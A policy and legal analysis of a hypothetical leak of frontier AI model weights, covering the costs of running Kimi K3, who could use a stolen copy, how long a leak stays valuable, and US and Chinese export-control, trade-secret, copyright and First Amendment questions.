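Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who run K3 themselves. The number is probably small, because paying a host is much cheaper. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, according to 快刀青衣. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen processors newer than Hyperstack's. If a lone user got the same speed from the $64-an-hour machines, which is probably generous, an hour would produce about 425,000 tokens at $150 per million, ten times the hosted price. An add-on that guesses several tokens ahead raised the speed to 370 tokens per second, but that would still cost $48 per million. A host can charge less because it serves many people at once on the same machines.

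Semafor reported that K3 uses far more tokens than American models, so its price per token makes it look cheaper than it is. The extra tokens also raise the cost of running it privately.

Several companies were ready to host K3 from the first day. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean, and NVIDIA (2026) added a trial service in August. Kargwal, in *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, advises most teams to try a hosted version before considering their own. Many people use open models through hosts. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in mid-July, before K3's weights were out, that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. That ranking excludes private use, and some organisations do run K3 themselves. *K2-Horizon*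 (2026), for example, tested a self-hosted copy.

Most of these hosts would probably refuse a stolen model. A host has to advertise a model to sell it, so the owner would soon find out and could sue. The host would also risk losing corporate customers and damaging its relations with chip suppliers. Even Moonshot's licence for K3 sets extra conditions for the largest hosting services, so they are used to needing a developer's consent. A cloud company that rents out bare machines is a weaker barrier because it may not know which model a customer is running.

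An illicit host might still appear somewhere that American courts can't easily reach. It would need expensive processors and a way to take payment, and its customers would have to trust it with everything they typed. Some people would accept that risk, but far fewer than use a model through an ordinary website.

### Who could use a leaked copy

Individuals have the least hardware. An enthusiast could rent machines by the hour or keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI processors but much slower. Hobbyists' legal risk would probably be small, since a developer is unlikely to sue thousands of them. But renting creates a payment record, which might deter people who would download a file at home.

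A well-funded criminal group could buy the equipment. RAND assumes such a group has $1 million to spend, more than three times the estimated price of eight processors. The group might have to recruit someone who could run them. Its members already risk prison for fraud or hacking, so stealing a model adds little to their legal risk, although investigators could trace a server. One group could also sell access to others, who would then need neither hardware nor skill.

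How much criminals would gain from a leaked model depends on what they can already download lawfully. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, solved 81 per cent. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, but a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent, so the removal left most of the ability in place. A leaked model would therefore have to be a good deal better than K3.1 Pro to make much difference to a criminal who could run either.

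Many companies could afford the servers and already employ people who can run them, but a company has assets a court could seize, customers to lose and employees who might report it. It can also use K3 lawfully, so it has little reason to risk running a leaked model. The exceptions would be a rival developer that wanted to study the leaked model in secret, and a company in a country whose courts would not enforce an American judgment.

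States have the money and the specialists, and foreign law barely restrains them. Restrictions on chip sales may do little to stop them, because running a model takes far fewer processors than training one. 张 reports that Huawei's Ascend chips supported K3 on the day of its release, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot had tested it on processors from companies other than NVIDIA. A public leak might matter most to smaller states that can buy a few servers but can't train a frontier model. A major power may have comparable models of its own, or may already have secretly stolen the file.

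### What the file would lack

Before publishing K3's weights, Moonshot AI worked with hosts and the maintainers of open-source software to get the details of running the model right. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that this was necessary because K3's design broke most of the assumptions in existing serving software, the programs that load a model and answer requests. LMSYS built its support with Moonshot and NVIDIA. Moonshot also published some of its own infrastructure, including fast low-level code and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

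If an employee leaked only the weights, other people would have to rebuild the serving software. This could be slow if the design were as unusual as K3's, and the maintainers of the main open-source programs might refuse to help. But the work would only have to be done once, as with the early fixes to LLaMA, and AI models can now do much of it. An early version of K3 handled most of the Moonshot team's optimisation of kernels, the low-level programs that run on the processors. Missing software would probably delay use of a leaked model by weeks or months, and badly optimised software would make the model slower and more expensive to run but no less intelligent.

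The developer's other tools seem to matter even less. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's coding tool and 67.3 with a simpler public one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's tool. A leaked model might depend more on its developer's tools than K3 does, but nothing in these results suggests that it would.

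Losing access to updates would be a greater loss for people with a stolen model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3's weights, and the additional training accounts for the jump in hacking scores. Lawful users of K3 could download the new version. People with a stolen model could train it further themselves, but that would take much more computing power than running it, as well as expertise that few of them have.

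### How long a leak would stay valuable

A leaked model loses much of its value once people can lawfully download an equally good one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a combined index of benchmarks to count the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index of general ability has averaged four months since January.

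The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at an estimated six to seven months. In October, Barry published that figure for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on a comparison of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones. K3.1 Pro's weights came out later, so the gap may have narrowed since. But Moonshot itself reported that K3.1 Pro was worse at exploiting software flaws than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, so the gap may not have changed much.

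A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In *K2-Horizon*'s test of finding errors in mathematical papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 per cent of the errors, GLM-5.3 found 51.5 per cent and K3 found 48.8 per cent. The six open-weight models tested found fewer errors between them than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Someone who wanted the strongest model would still have had a reason to prefer a stolen copy.

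For a model that the developer eventually releases, a rough estimate is:

useful life of a leak = open-weight lag + time copied before release − time needed to publish it and get it running

If an insider copied a model two months before its release, roughly the lead that the America First Policy Institute estimated for undisclosed models, and it took a month to publish the copy and get it running, the leaked model would stay ahead of models that can be lawfully downloaded for about four months with a three-month lag, or seven to eight months with the cybersecurity lag. If the insider copied it three months after release instead, its general advantage would be gone by the time anyone could use it, but its cybersecurity advantage would last another two or three months.

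These estimates assume that open-weight developers will keep catching up at the same rate, which they may not. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and he notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If closed developers start keeping their best models for internal use, the gap between those models and anything the public can download could grow without appearing in his figures. Open-weight developers would also lose the chance to train on those models' answers. Withholding a model prevents misuse through ordinary accounts, but it could keep a stolen copy valuable for much longer.

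## Export controls on published code and weights

If someone leaked the weights of a restricted model, the US government would have to decide whether export law still applied to a file that anyone could download. It faced a similar problem in the 1990s with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon appeared abroad. At the time, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a State Department licence could be a crime. The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, but federal prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

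By then a conviction would have made little difference to PGP's availability. In 1995 MIT Press had printed its source code as a book, which people could lawfully take abroad, scan and turn back into a program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), issued after the investigation had ended, kept a note that exempts encryption source code in a printed book but not the same code in electronic form.

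Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained that speech. But the court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the Ninth Circuit never issued a final ruling.

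The United States loosened its export controls on encryption software in stages. In November 1996, President Clinton moved most of it from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce still treated it more strictly than other software, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) excludes it from the department's general guidance on published technology. In January 2000, Commerce let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government, and today most public encryption code needs no notice.

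PGP is good evidence that export law cannot recall a program once people abroad have copies. It is weaker evidence about stolen weights, because Zimmermann wanted everyone to have PGP. Users could get new versions from him and his collaborators, and nobody who passed the program on was handling stolen property. A company that controlled patents on PGP's method did accuse him of infringing them, but the program kept spreading. PGP was also easier to copy and run than a frontier model, since it fitted on a floppy disk and worked on an ordinary computer. American software companies lobbied hard against the encryption rules because they wanted to sell secure products abroad, whereas AI companies would want the government to suppress a stolen model.

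### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The new entry, 4E091, was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The agency reasoned that a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part worth controlling. It also warned that sending weights to any foreign country, even an ally, increases the risk of theft.

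The entry covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of that number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so a similar model would cross the threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. The threshold is based on training compute rather than ability, so a very capable model trained efficiently could fall below it.

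King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the control list entry for model weights excludes open-weight models, however much computation went into them, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. A developer would therefore need a licence to store a closed model's weights in Brazil, but could post the same file publicly on Hugging Face without one. If a leaked model counted as open-weight, the second exclusion would also remove every weaker closed model from the control list.

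The rule's legal status is unclear. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. According to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, the department had still not removed it from the regulations by mid-2026. In May 2026 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Another law firm, Pillsbury, concluded that the 2025 rule therefore "remains legally in effect". That may be correct, but Commerce is also the agency that investigates violations, and a defendant charged under 4E091 could argue that the government had publicly said it would not enforce the rule.

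### China's draft controls

China may soon regulate its own models. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order of June 2026, by contrast, shut off hosted access in practice while the weights stayed where they were.

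China's draft rules exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Leaked weights are not a paper or, in the usual sense, an open-source release, because the owner has not licensed anyone to use them. If the final text keeps that wording, Chinese officials would have a stronger argument than American officials that stolen weights remain subject to export controls. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

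### Can a thief publish?

American export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is "published". The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, defines this as anything "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including by posting it on a public website. A company's confidential information generally doesn't qualify, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). Weights on a developer's guarded servers are therefore not published. But the definition doesn't specify who must do the publishing.

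A member of the public pointed out this gap when the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the definition in 2016. The agency agreed that the definition did not appear to address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner", but replied that other laws and regulations dealt with such cases. It did not say whether export controls would deal with them too.

The wording favours the view that stolen weights would count as published once anyone could download them. The test is whether the public has the item, and Commerce wrote explicit exceptions for items it wanted to keep controlling even when they were already online. One exception covers some encryption software, and another covers computer files for making guns that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. Neither mentions theft or model weights.

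The Department of State (2015) proposed that military data released without official authorisation should not count as public. Export Law Blog called this a Catch-22, because information would be free to export once it was public, but would be public only if the government had approved its release. The Commerce Department received thirty comments opposing the provision and replied that its own definition had no equivalent.

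The government could reasonably reply that it seems absurd for a thief to be able to free a controlled item from export law by committing another crime. The definition of "published" also requires that there be no restrictions on sharing the item, and a developer whose trade secret is on a torrent has not given permission to share it. Commerce has said that copyright does not count as such a restriction, but in the same passage it did not mention trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. No court appears to have decided the question, though the government would have the harder case to make.

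Whether a public leak counts as publication matters less for the leaker than for later users, whom it might free from export law. An employee who sends controlled weights to a foreign buyer or server before they are public has exported an unpublished item either way. If the buyer keeps the file private, it remains unpublished and the licence requirement still applies.

Commerce could also bring published weights under export controls by adding them to its list of exceptions. It added files for making guns in 2020, seven years after people downloaded the first widely known design about 100,000 times in two days. The exception lets the government act against an American website that hosts such files, but it could not retrieve the copies people already had.

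### What the leaker could face

A leaker would have most to fear from criminal law, and prosecutors would have several statutes to choose from:

| Offence | Maximum prison term per count | Main difficulty for prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Export without a required licence | 20 years | The weights must be under control at the time |
| Economic espionage | 15 years | Proving an intention to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft would |
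| Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | Proving an intention to benefit someone economically |
| Unlawfully disclosing national defence information | 10 years | Showing that a company's weights are such information |

The export offence also carries a fine of up to $1 million, but it may now be the hardest to charge. Lutnick has withdrawn the June licence requirement, and Commerce does not enforce 4E091. Prosecutors could still rely on older controls if the file went to an embargoed country or a foreign military-intelligence agency.

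Theft of trade secrets is the most likely charge, but it fits a leaker who sells the model better than one who posts it in protest. The protester might argue that he did not intend anyone to profit. Prosecutors could answer that free access to a paid model is an economic benefit, and he would plainly know that the leak would injure the developer. The federal law against computer hacking may not help prosecutors much, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break that law merely by misusing information their job entitles them to open.

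Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what a court would impose. Linwei Ding, for example, received less than a year despite a ten-year maximum on each count of theft. A judge would probably punish someone who irreversibly published a dangerous model much more severely. Prison sentences in the closest cases range from seven years for Peter Williams to forty for Joshua Schulte.

### People who receive, repost or host the file

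The trade-secret statutes also apply to anyone who receives or possesses a secret knowing that someone stole it. A friend who helps the leaker upload the file, or a rival company that buys it, would face the same maximum sentence as the thief. It is less clear whether the statutes cover someone who downloads the file after thousands of others have, because the file may no longer be secret enough to count as a trade secret.

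California's courts considered whether trade-secret law could stop the spread of published code in a case about DeCSS, a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs. An industry association sued Andrew Bunner, who had reposted the program, for revealing its trade secrets. The state's Supreme Court held in 2003 that an order to take the program down could be compatible with free speech. The next year, a lower appeals court lifted the order because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's trade-secret claim against third parties would weaken as copies of its model spread, although its claim against the leaker would survive.

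Copyright would be more useful to the developer because it still applies after publication, but nobody knows whether it covers weights. American copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity, whereas an automatic process sets a model's weights to reduce its errors. A developer could argue that people chose the data, design and training method, or that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright does protect. Meta asserted copyright when it tried to remove LLaMA from the internet, but the dispute never reached a judge.

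This doubt affects websites that store files for their users. They can avoid liability for users' copyright infringement by removing material when the owner complains, but a complaint has no legal force if copyright doesn't protect the file. Federal law also gives websites broad immunity from civil claims over what users post. That immunity doesn't cover intellectual property claims, but Congress specified that the federal trade-secret law it passed in 2016 doesn't count as intellectual property law for this purpose. A website could therefore have a good defence against a developer's federal trade-secret suit, but the immunity wouldn't protect it from federal prosecution.

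A company that ran the stolen model for customers would be in a worse position because it would be using the file itself, and it might also be responsible for the model's answers. Bloomfield and colleagues write that if a public model gives foreign citizens controlled biological information, the company that developed or deployed it may have made a deemed export. This would apply even if the weights counted as published.

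A cloud provider that only rents out machines could usually say that it didn't know what a customer was running. The guidance that accompanied the 2025 rule called for American cloud companies to be careful when training advanced models for certain foreign-owned customers. According to King & Spalding, it covered training a model and handing over its weights, not serving customers who bring a finished model.

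### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment would give the thief little help, because it does not include a right to steal. It could do more to protect someone who only reposted the file. In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had not made the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A court might extend that ruling to a leaked memo about a model's dangers, but extending it to the model itself would be harder, because people can learn almost nothing from the weights without running them on a computer.

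Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as Bernstein did, but that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a "clear claim" to be pure speech because they are built from and model human expression. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, because material made from speech does not automatically communicate anything. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a complete ban on sharing them would interfere with that.

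A licensing scheme could face a First Amendment challenge even if weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they describe limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. American courts are especially suspicious of such bans. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. That advice is sensible for models that developers publish openly, but a narrow rule against redistributing stolen weights would be easier to defend.

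### Controls at chokepoints

Most of these legal tools depend on finding a defendant whom American courts can reach. The 2025 rule covers even foreign-made weights if a developer produced them on certain American-controlled chips, and it extends to fine-tuned or quantised versions. But China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and an American court could do little to a Chinese company running a stolen model unless the company had assets or customers abroad. The government could impose sanctions, as it did on Ding's company, but the company would still have its copy of the model.

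Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can still work after that, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that many users need and few people supply. For a leaked model, the obvious candidates are the chips that run it, the companies that host it and the specialists who can set it up.

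Chips are the most familiar of these, but the existing limits are aimed at training large models and allow far more chips than it takes to run one. Under one exception in the 2025 rule, a foreign buyer outside China and other arms-embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence. An NVIDIA H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the allowance came to roughly 1,700 H100s. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 chips. A limit low enough to stop people running a leaked model would also block a great deal of ordinary business.

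The government has also tried to regulate later users of hardware. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations bars people from dealing in an item when they know someone has exported it illegally or is about to. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes guidance that applied this prohibition to Huawei's Ascend chips and advised companies to check that every earlier transfer had been lawful. The prohibition could also cover a company that knowingly used stolen weights, but only if the weights were still subject to the regulations, which again depends on the meaning of "published".

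Controls on people avoid that problem. Americans anywhere in the world need permission to knowingly support certain foreign activities. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of services that may assist the development of biological weapons, and similar rules cover help for some foreign military-intelligence agencies. An American engineer who set up a leaked model for such an agency could break the law even if exporting the file was legal. These controls are narrow, but unlike most of the others, they would not weaken as the file spread.

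Critics doubt that export controls suit AI models at all. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* calls controls on open models porous, because people can get round them through theft or intermediaries, and adds that they do little about misuse inside the United States. The second point is especially relevant to a leak, because an American criminal who runs a stolen model at home to attack an American hospital has exported nothing. A later commentary in Just Security says that controls may delay the spread of models but are unlikely to succeed once developers worldwide are adapting and sharing them.

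Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and pays more attention to the firms that provide access to models. But someone running a stolen copy on private hardware has no provider. The critics are right that controls at chokepoints can be evaded, but even a few months' delay could cover much of the time in which a stolen model was better than the lawful alternatives.

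### Banning use and preventing it

The June order bound only Anthropic, and no federal law appears to make it a crime simply to run a particular model. Congress could pass one, but it would affect people differently depending on how visible they are and how much they have to lose.

Encryption in the 1990s shows how large that difference can be. A foreigner could download PGP for free, but Netscape gave most foreign customers a web browser with 40-bit keys. The American version used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many, or about 3 × 10²⁶. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days. Netscape obeyed the export rules because it was a large American company, and its compliance left millions of people with worse security.

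Corgea, a security company, compares those rules with the June order and concludes that controls mainly restrict the people who least need stopping. That is a little too harsh, because keeping a leaked model out of ordinary products would greatly reduce how many people use it. But the encryption rules did not stop the foreign spies and criminals they were meant to hinder from downloading PGP, and those people had the strongest reasons to get it.
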